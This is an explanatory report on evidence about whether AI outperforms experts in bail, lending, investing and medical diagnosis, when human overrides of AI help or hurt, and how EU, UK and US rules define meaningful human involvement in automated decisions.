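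In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them fail to return. The strict judge releases 80, and 15 fail to return. The algorithm then picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If 7 of those 10 were among the people who failed to return, jailing all 10 would leave 80 released and 11 failing to return. That is four fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of releases. The calculation uses only observed outcomes.

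Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges, who jailed many low-risk defendants as well as the next riskiest. Judges also released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to return to court. In a simulation of the whole system, the algorithm could have cut failures to appear in court, which the main analysis counted as crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

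In the example, the lenient judge still chose the first 10 people to jail, so the comparison tests only how well the algorithm chooses the next 10. It offers no direct evidence about releasing people whom even the most lenient judge would jail, so the large figures for the whole system depend on further assumptions about them. The study also tested predictions against past decisions, and no court let the algorithm decide.

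Judges may also have had other aims. New York law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return, but a judge might have jailed someone to protect a frightened witness. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such aims and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. This makes it less likely that judges were giving up accuracy for an aim they considered more important, although nobody can test every aim a judge might have.

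### Lending and investing

A bank has the same problem with applicants it refuses, but it can run an experiment that a court could not easily justify. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied an American car-loan company that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The profit figure matters because either side could have lowered its default rate by refusing more people. Of the comparisons here, this comes closest to showing that AI made better decisions in practice, because the company lent real money based on those decisions and observed who repaid.

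However, decisions that are better for the lender may not be better for borrowers. An algorithm could raise profits by finding reliable borrowers whom people overlooked or by charging desperate borrowers more, and a regulator would want to know which it was.

Share prices are public, so a researcher can see how every investment turned out, including the ones a fund manager rejected. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao and colleagues (2024) built an AI analyst that predicted stock returns better than most human analysts did. The humans still had an advantage with companies in financial distress and those whose value lay in assets such as patents and brands. In *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*, DeHaan and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to adjust the portfolios of American mutual funds from 1990 to 2020 using only public information. It beat 93% of the funds' managers.

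But the algorithm never had to trade against anyone. It applied modern methods to old markets, where few competitors had them, and deHaan and colleagues accept that the advantage would shrink if every fund used such a tool. Trading costs can also cancel out the gain. Suppose a strategy beats the market by 2% a year before costs but replaces the whole portfolio every month, at a cost of 0.2% each time. Trading would then cost 2.4% a year, and the investor would do better with an index fund.

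Testing language models on past events poses a further problem, because the models may have read about the outcomes during training. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira et al., 2025) found that models could recall exact values of economic data from the period covered by their training. Telling a model to ignore what it knew of later events did not reliably help, and models could often identify companies whose names had been removed. A model that seems to predict the 2020 crash may just remember it. Only a test on events after the model's training ended can rule this out.

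Longer tests have been less favourable. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li et al., 2025) tested published strategies on more than 100 stocks over two decades, and much of the advantage reported in earlier papers disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too bold when they fell. The evidence that AI outperforms people is therefore much stronger for predicting who will repay a loan than for beating the stock market, where rivals quickly copy a successful method.

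### What "outperforms" can mean

Some decisions have a checkable answer. A biopsy can show whether a tumour is cancerous, and Wyoming's rule settles which state's law applies. For these decisions, outperforming experts should mean making fewer harmful errors than they do on the cases they actually see, when they can use their normal resources. AI has met parts of this standard in medicine and law. It has rarely met all of it in one study, because the easiest cases to mark are often ones that someone has selected and written up.

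For bail, loans, investments and many treatments, the outcome is known only later or only for some of the people affected. An AI that predicts past outcomes accurately may still choose badly among people whom experts turned away. To show that it outperforms experts, researchers have to show that it produces better results for a comparable group, which requires random assignment or something close to it. They also have to choose which results count. An algorithm may reduce missed court dates more than judges do, but whether it makes better bail decisions depends on what else bail is for.

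Other decisions depend on values, such as whether to enforce a harsh rule or accept a dangerous operation. Researchers can still measure whether an AI applies a stated principle more consistently than people do, agrees with experts more often, or recommends what well-informed patients later choose. An AI could do well by one of these standards and badly by another, and researchers could not determine which matters most by collecting more data.

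The 84-year-old's case involves all these kinds of decision. A biopsy can confirm the tumour, and trials can provide an estimate of how much an operation would extend his life. An AI could judge both more accurately than his doctors and still be no better than they are at choosing for him.

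## Whether a person with the last word improves on AI alone

Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a doctor with the final decision overrides it in 10 of them. If the AI was wrong in 3 of those 10, she corrects three errors and adds seven, so only 86 of the final decisions are right. Like the doctor in the earlier example who also overrode the AI on hunches, she would break even only if half of her overrides were right. In general,

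final accuracy = a + k × (2q − 1),

where a is the AI's accuracy, k is the share of cases in which she overrides it, and q is the share of those overrides that are right. Here that gives 0.90 + 0.10 × (0.6 − 1) = 0.86.

This doctor is good at spotting the AI's errors. The AI is wrong in one case in ten, so random overrides would be right one time in ten, while hers are right three times in ten. But her overrides would have to be right half the time, five times as often as chance, just to avoid making things worse. If the AI's accuracy rose to 98%, they would have to be right 25 times as often as chance, because only one recommendation in 50 would be wrong. A veto therefore becomes harder to use well as AI improves, even if the doctor's skill stays the same.

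The break-even point moves when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, a doctor breaks even by being right one time in three when she overrides an "all clear" and two times in three when she dismisses a warning. A cautious doctor can therefore make the final decisions less accurate and still reduce harm.

### What the experiments found on average

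To find out whether the person helps, researchers need to score the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported all three scores. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. This second result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

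One set of experiments in the pool shows both patterns. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly on their own, barely better than guessing, and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. With the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at telling when to trust the AI, which would explain why a veto works worst where the AI's lead is largest.

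Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrank that loss to 0.20. Only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone, so the other 397 could show that AI helps people but couldn't test whether adding a person improves on AI alone.

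AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. More seriously, the results varied enormously between experiments, so an average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or court. Many experiments in this field also use tasks that nobody does for a living. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research, lists predicting the food preferences of aliens and guessing the number of jellybeans in a picture. A doctor might know things about her patient that nobody could know about an alien, so studies of professionals doing their own work are better evidence.

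### Radiologists who saw the AI's answer

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. For some X-rays, they also showed the radiologists the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, and for some they added the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They counted a reading as accurate if it matched the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

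The AI scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. It also slowed them down by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes the radiologists made when combining the AI's estimate with their own. They gave the AI's estimate too little weight, which by itself would only have wasted part of its value. They also treated it as separate evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same picture. Dislike of the AI does not seem to be the cause, since the radiologists had studied 50 examples of its output beforehand and only 16% thought it inaccurate.

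That second mistake can make a decision worse. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%. The AI gives a warning that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If the warning is based only on that shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 20%. If she counts it as fresh evidence, her estimate rises to 50%, and she may order a test she had rightly decided against.

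In the experiment, the AI's estimates improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened it when the AI was unsure. On average, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, but the effect varied between radiologists, and 48% of them improved.

A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided reading with the AI's estimate scored 0.88, better than the AI alone. The radiologists' readings were therefore worth collecting, but the benefit was lost when the radiologists weighed those readings against the AI's estimate themselves. This matters for the knowledge argument because it separates having useful information from making the final decision.

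The AI in this experiment was an older image classifier, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to generative AI. Radiologists might also learn to use the AI better over months of practice. But the experiment shows that giving an expert more information does not always make her more accurate, even when she thinks well of the source.

### The Swedish mammography trial

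The largest trial of AI in medicine looks much more favourable to people working with AI. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

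Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the last one found nothing. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that screening with AI was not substantially worse. Radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

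This is strong evidence for using AI in screening, but it doesn't show that radiologists improve on AI, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. At the same false-alarm rate, the AI alone might have caught 78% of the cancers, which would mean the radiologists added something, or 84%, which would mean they overruled some correct warnings. The trial therefore doesn't tell a hospital whether to keep a radiologist on every scan.

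### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included the missing comparison with AI alone. The team included Parsons and Rodman, who later defended leaving the final decision to doctors. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and a randomly chosen group could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

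The researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4, whereas the physicians had to work out how to use it themselves. Some of the gap may therefore come from poor prompts rather than from physicians wrongly overriding the model. But practising doctors would also have to write their own prompts, and the written cases gave the physicians in the study no private information that could have helped them outperform the model.

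In the trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, errors planted in the AI's advice lowered physicians' scores. Doctors can evidently accept bad advice as well as reject good advice, and a veto is useful only to someone who can tell good from bad.

Combining several opinions may work better than having one doctor judge the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI made different mistakes. In such a group, the doctor contributes an opinion but has no veto, and it would be harder to say who made the diagnosis.

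### Judges who override risk scores

In one American city, most bail judges who overrode an algorithm made worse decisions than the algorithm would have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied the city's judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The algorithm advised the judges whether to release or jail each defendant before trial. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to jail.

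A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient, which is not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. Selective labels are a problem here too, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so they could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

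At the same release rates, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges' choices than under the algorithm's. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. A person with the last word can improve on the algorithm, but only 10% of these judges did.

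The best judges differed from the rest in how they used information that the algorithm lacked, though they were no more experienced and overrode the algorithm about as often. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to memorable cases. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in their results.

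#### When judges want something else

An override can look like a mistake when the judge is pursuing a different aim from the one being scored. Bail judges in that city could legally consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so it is fair to score them on those outcomes, but judges who sentence people have more to consider.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied Virginia judges who received risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of jail. Judges responded to the scores, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail received one, and reoffending did not clearly fall.

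One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who had high risk scores because young people reoffend more often. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, since a 19-year-old may be less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. The gap between young and older defendants' chances of going to jail widened by 4 percentage points in practice, compared with 15 in a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations.

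In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the algorithm, there would have been less imprisonment overall but longer sentences for young people. Whether the judges' overrides improved on the algorithm therefore depends on how much one values lighter sentences for teenagers. The predictions the judges overrode were also weak. Even a better algorithm that the researchers built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

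Some hidden aims are less respectable than mercy. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A judge who jails a harmless defendant for this reason is protecting her career at his expense.

### Managers and loan officers

Employers have less reason than courts to value mercy, but their managers also override recommendations badly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test helped the firms choose people who stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire applicants with lower scores, but those who did so more often ended up with workers who left sooner than those hired by other managers from similar applicant pools.

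Length of employment is an incomplete measure, because a manager might accept a shorter stay from someone unusually good at the job. But replacing staff is expensive in this kind of work, and a manager with real insight into applicants should be able to find some who will stay. The test was also much simpler than modern AI, which suggests that even fairly simple tools can outperform people.

The evidence from lending is more encouraging. *Second Opinions* examines LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly chose some borrowers for a human check after its algorithm had priced their loans. Reviewers charged higher interest rates than the algorithm did to borrowers with identical credit profiles. Their changes also helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted. *Second Opinions* attributes this to better judgment of risk rather than to higher rates pushing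 borrowers into default. The reviewers had found something the algorithm missed, probably because checking a borrower gave them a chance to learn more about him.

These reviewers adjusted interest rates, however, and a mistaken adjustment does less harm than a mistaken veto. A reviewer who suspects a problem can add half a percentage point to the rate, and if she is wrong, the borrower pays slightly more but still gets the loan.

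*The value of Man in AI and Man* follows a small-business lender that tried all three arrangements. Loan officers decided until 2020, AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and then officers regained the power to approve loans that the AI had rejected. The company wanted to reach customers whose prospects the data did not capture well, and it was also responding to a cap on interest rates. It had already tried AI alone, so it must have expected the officers to add something when it paid to bring them back.

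Letting loan officers reverse the AI's rejections also makes the officers easier to evaluate, because the lender finds out whether those borrowers repay.

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

People overrode or adjusted AI successfully mostly when they had relevant information it lacked. This is the "broken leg" argument, and the studies support a limited form of it. Clinical histories helped the radiologists, and the best judges made good use of facts outside the algorithm. In research that UCLA Anderson Review describes, as many as 15% of higher-risk borrowers trying to refinance a mortgage looked too risky on paper but were sound. Local underwriters avoided about half of these mistaken refusals and also made fewer loans that were likely to fail. The data predate lenders' use of AI, but an AI's inputs would also lack this local knowledge.

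Extra information is not enough, though. The weaker judges had the same reports as the best ones, but using the extra facts in them made their decisions worse. A fact seems to help only if it predicts the outcome strongly enough to outweigh everything the AI has already taken into account, as a broken leg does. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is not that predictive.

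In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI's estimates improved the judgments of radiologists who were unsure and worsened the judgments of those who were already confident that a patient was healthy. They also cite research in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would gain from AI, though those who judged their own accuracy well gained more. A hospital that gives its most senior doctors the widest power to override the AI may therefore be choosing the wrong people.

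Workload limits how much anyone can find out. The bail hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges generally decided beforehand from a written report, so they had little chance of discovering a fact that nobody had written down. None of these override studies varied how busy people were, so they don't measure how much an extra ten minutes would help. More time would probably help most where someone can use it to ask a question or make a phone call, and least where they would only look longer at the same scan.

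Whether people get better at overriding an algorithm depends on the feedback they get. The bail judges heard about the occasional disaster but not about the people they had jailed unnecessarily, so experience did more to frighten them than to improve their accuracy. A court could regularly tell each judge how often the defendants she released against the algorithm's advice returned to court.

An organisation can also restrict overrides. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), an interview about a study of loan decisions, recommends "structuring when and how overrides should occur" instead of leaving this to each person. For example, a rule might let clinicians override the AI only if they name a fact it did not have. This would prevent many overrides based on hunches, including some good ones, since an experienced nurse may correctly sense that a patient is getting worse before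 she can say why.

Courts could go further and let only the best judges override. This would use the skill of the 10% without the errors of the rest. But a court would need many cases to tell a skilled judge from a lucky one, and a defendant might reasonably object if his chance of a human decision depended on which judge he got.

### Splitting cases instead of giving a veto on all of them

A person can also have the final decision on some cases and no role in the others. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 scans. It is confident about 800 of them and right on 98% of those. On the other 200, it is right 70% of the time and a radiologist is right 80%. If she can veto the AI on every scan, she also overrides it on 40 of the 800 confident ones, and is right in 10 of those.

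| | Right on the 800 confident scans | Right on the 200 uncertain scans | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 784 | 140 | 924 |
| Radiologist has a veto on every scan | 764 | 160 | 924 |
| AI decides the 800, radiologist the 200 | 784 | 160 | 944 |

In this hypothetical hospital, the veto cancels out everything she adds on the uncertain scans. The split preserves her contribution, and she does only a fifth of the work.

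Agarwal and colleagues used their radiologists' real results to calculate the best way to assign cases when checking for one lung condition. Each case could go to the AI, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. If missing the condition cost less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because radiologists' time is expensive. If a miss was very costly, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Compared with radiologists working alone, the most accurate split made fewer costly errors and saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

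The Swedish mammography trial used a milder version of this, in which the AI determined how many radiologists read each scan, but at least one always did. Vara's system goes further by letting clearly normal mammograms go unread by a radiologist.

There is less direct evidence that splitting beats a veto than these calculations might suggest. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task between people and AI in advance. The combinations did slightly better than either party alone, but the gain could have been due to chance. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. Dividing the parts of a task is also not quite the same as dividing the cases.

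#### Where a split can go wrong

Cases that are hard for AI may be even harder for people. *Rise of the Machines*, the car-loan experiment in which an algorithm earned higher profits than human underwriters, found that the two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. A lender that automated the simple loans and sent the difficult ones to people would have given people the loans on which they did worst relative to the algorithm. The division of cases between AI and people has to be based on measuring who does better on each kind, not on a manager's sense of which ones need "human judgment".

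A split also leaves nobody to catch the AI's confident errors. If the patient with the broken leg is among the 800, the radiologist never sees him. This is most dangerous when circumstances change for everyone at once. *When Models Fail* (2025) found that automated car-loan underwriting performed substantially worse during the COVID-19 pandemic. An applicant's file could look as good as ever even though his employer had just closed.

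A hospital can reduce this risk without having someone approve every scan. It can let patients and their doctors request a human reading, which brings in people who may know about the broken leg. It can also have radiologists read a random sample of the confident scans. A 5% sample would be 40 scans and would contain fewer than one error on average while the AI was working normally. If a new scanner caused the AI to misread 20% of the confident scans, the sample would contain about eight errors, and the hospital could send all the scans back to radiologists.

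The best way to divide cases between people and AI will also change as people learn. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that many more cases should go to a radiologist working with an AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimates with their own knowledge. If training could teach them to do that, the case for keeping people involved would be stronger, even if the AI was no worse.

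## How much a person must contribute for the law to call a decision human

Suppose a bank's AI recommends whether to approve each loan, and a loan officer accepts 98% of its recommendations, spending less than a minute on each. The bank tells applicants that she makes the decisions. If the law treats them as the AI's decisions, an applicant may have a right to an explanation and a human review, and in the European Union (EU) the bank may be breaking the law. The amount of human involvement the law requires also limits how far a bank or hospital can let AI settle easy cases alone.

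### The EU's ban on purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

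The word "solely" seems to let banks avoid the rule by having someone click "refuse". In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed part of that loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what her score was based on. The company described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and it argued that its customers made the decisions.

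*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) established that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR has three conditions. There must be a decision, which the Court read broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The decision must be based solely on automated processing, as the credit agency SCHUFA's scores were. It must also affect the person significantly, and the German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was low.

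The Court worried that applicants would otherwise be unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not owe the woman one because the bank had made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score was calculated. Under the ruling, this kind of scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

Having a person at the bank therefore does not guarantee that the decision is human. That depends on how heavily the bank relies on the score, which Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out was a factual finding by the German court. The CJEU did not say what share of refusals would be low enough to fall outside Article 22. The ruling also applies less clearly to a bank that runs its own AI. Such a bank can explain the AI's output itself, so there is no gap between two companies, but the Court's broad definition of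 a decision could still cover that output.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A of the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

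The 2025 Act also made it less important whether a decision counts as human. British companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions, let those people make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), explains what counts as meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the underlying data into account. She should do this for every person, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system does not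 count, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. By this standard, the decision on a mammogram that no radiologist reads is automated, however carefully people defined "clearly normal".

The ICO attributes a decision to the organisation, not the software, when the software only applies a simple fixed rule. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards, for example, the shop made that decision and the software applies it. The same presumably holds for a bank that refuses everyone who earns less than £20,000, but not for a bank whose model weighs an applicant's payment behaviour against dozens of other signals.

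The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that when the ICO looked at recruitment, most employers believed their software only supported hiring managers' decisions. In the ICO's case study, the software rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review everyone. He reads the green candidates' answers but only glances at the red candidates' answers before rejecting them. The ICO classes these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time. Two people who apply for the same job on the same day can therefore have different legal rights, depending on how closely the manager read their answers.

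In 2019 the ICO wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) relays its warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because a careful reviewer of a very good AI will also agree with it nearly every time. Frequent agreement is a reason to look for evidence of real review, but it does not prove that none took place.

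That evidence may not exist. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, recommends a log of overrides and the reasons for them, which would not cover the 98% of cases in which the loan officer agreed. The 2026 draft is better because it tells organisations to record how a person was involved in the decision. The draft was not yet final in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), and the ICO also has to write a code of practice that courts must take into account. The Act sets no minimum review time, but ministers could set one because they can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

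### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mostly about how companies design AI systems rather than how individual decisions are made. A company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, draws on Article 14 to help organisations judge when human intervention is meaningful under the GDPR. It quotes a complaint that the courts have provided few precedents.

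Lenders do not have to comply yet. The EU postponed these obligations through amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* includes credit scoring among those uses and gives August 2028 as the date for AI in medical devices.

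Article 14 sets one numerical requirement, which applies to software that identifies people remotely from a face or other physical trait. Normally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. For credit scoring, the person overseeing the AI must be able to override it, but Article 14 sets no minimum time for reviewing a case and no maximum rate of agreement with the AI.

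### California and Colorado

California and Colorado have new rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that companies must follow from 1 January 2027, but a human reviewer has a different effect in each state.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A decision falls outside the regulations if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that Colorado has no such blanket exclusion for decisions that a person reviews.

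In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when AI "materially influences" a decision on matters such as loans, jobs, housing, insurance or health care. The AI's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the AI's role, and the person can ask for human review where commercially reasonable. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start.

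Colorado's attorney general can clarify what "materially influence" means, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards for comment in August. Standard 1 treats a factor as de minimis only if its effect is trifling, trivial or incidental, while Standard 2 does so if it is not a substantial factor.

Both versions presume that the AI materially influenced a decision about an individual if its output was about that individual, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, and the outcome was consistent with it. To rebut this presumption under Standard 1, a company could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before the AI's output was available. Under Standard 2, it could show that someone with enough expertise and authority analysed substantial other information, and that this information supported the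 outcome. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, companies will probably find Standard 2 easier to satisfy.

Standard 1 comes close to measuring influence as the difference between a person's decisions before and after seeing the AI's output, because it rewards companies that keep a record of the first decision. But it also accepts a final decision that differs from the AI's output as evidence against influence. The lender in the earlier example, who went from $10,000 to $14,000 when the software recommended $20,000, could use the remaining $6,000 difference to argue that she was independent. The weakness of Standard 2 is that an officer can study plenty of other information and still interpret all of it in light of a score she saw first.

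Byte Back reports that the draft rules would also bar the person who reviews a contested decision from using ADMT in the review. That would make the review more independent. But if the AI predicts repayment better than people do, the review could also be less accurate, and some applicants would then get loans they cannot afford.

### Rules for insurers, courts and investment advice

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has prohibited health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may still approve care by itself, which makes sense if the main danger is a wrongful refusal. The law sets no minimum time for the clinician's review. Cigna's average of 1.2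 seconds per file would clearly be too short, but it would be harder to say whether 40 seconds would be enough.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court barred judges from using a COMPAS risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. This requirement is useful, but it is a weak test of the score's influence. Most cases could justify a range of sentences, so a judge who would have chosen three years can find sound reasons for five after seeing a high score.

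Other rules for judges and arbitrators specify who must decide but not how much that person must contribute. In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court declared that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the judgment. In October 2025 the judiciary of England and Wales reissued guidance that makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, advised arbitrators that year not to hand their decision-making power to AI. These rules protect the formal authority of judges and arbitrators but give them no way to show that they also have real authority.

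Under the EU's rules for investment firms, a firm that recommends investments through an automated system is as responsible for their suitability as if an employee had chosen them. The rules don't require a person to approve the advice, so nobody has to decide how much a person must contribute to it.

### The thresholds compared

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as applied to SCHUFA | The score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it | In force |
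| UK GDPR Article 22A | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to understand and override the AI | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| California ADMT regulations | A reviewer analyses the output and other information, and can change the decision | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The AI's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
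| California SB 1120 | A licensed clinician makes any refusal based on medical necessity | In force |
| *State v. Loomis* | The risk score is not determinative | Applies in Wisconsin |
| China's Supreme People's Court | The judge decides, and AI is only a reference | Issued in 2022 |
| EU rules on investment advice | None, because the firm is responsible either way | In force |

### The loan officer under each rule

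The SCHUFA test depends on how often a bad score leads to a refusal, which the loan officer's overall 98% agreement rate doesn't measure. Suppose the AI recommends 900 approvals and 100 refusals, and she overrides 20 of these 1,000 recommendations. If all 20 were refusals that she turned into loans, she followed 80% of the AI's refusals, and a court might hesitate to call that "almost all". If all 20 were approvals that she turned down, she followed every refusal. The bank would need to count refusals separately, and a court would still have to choose the cut-off.

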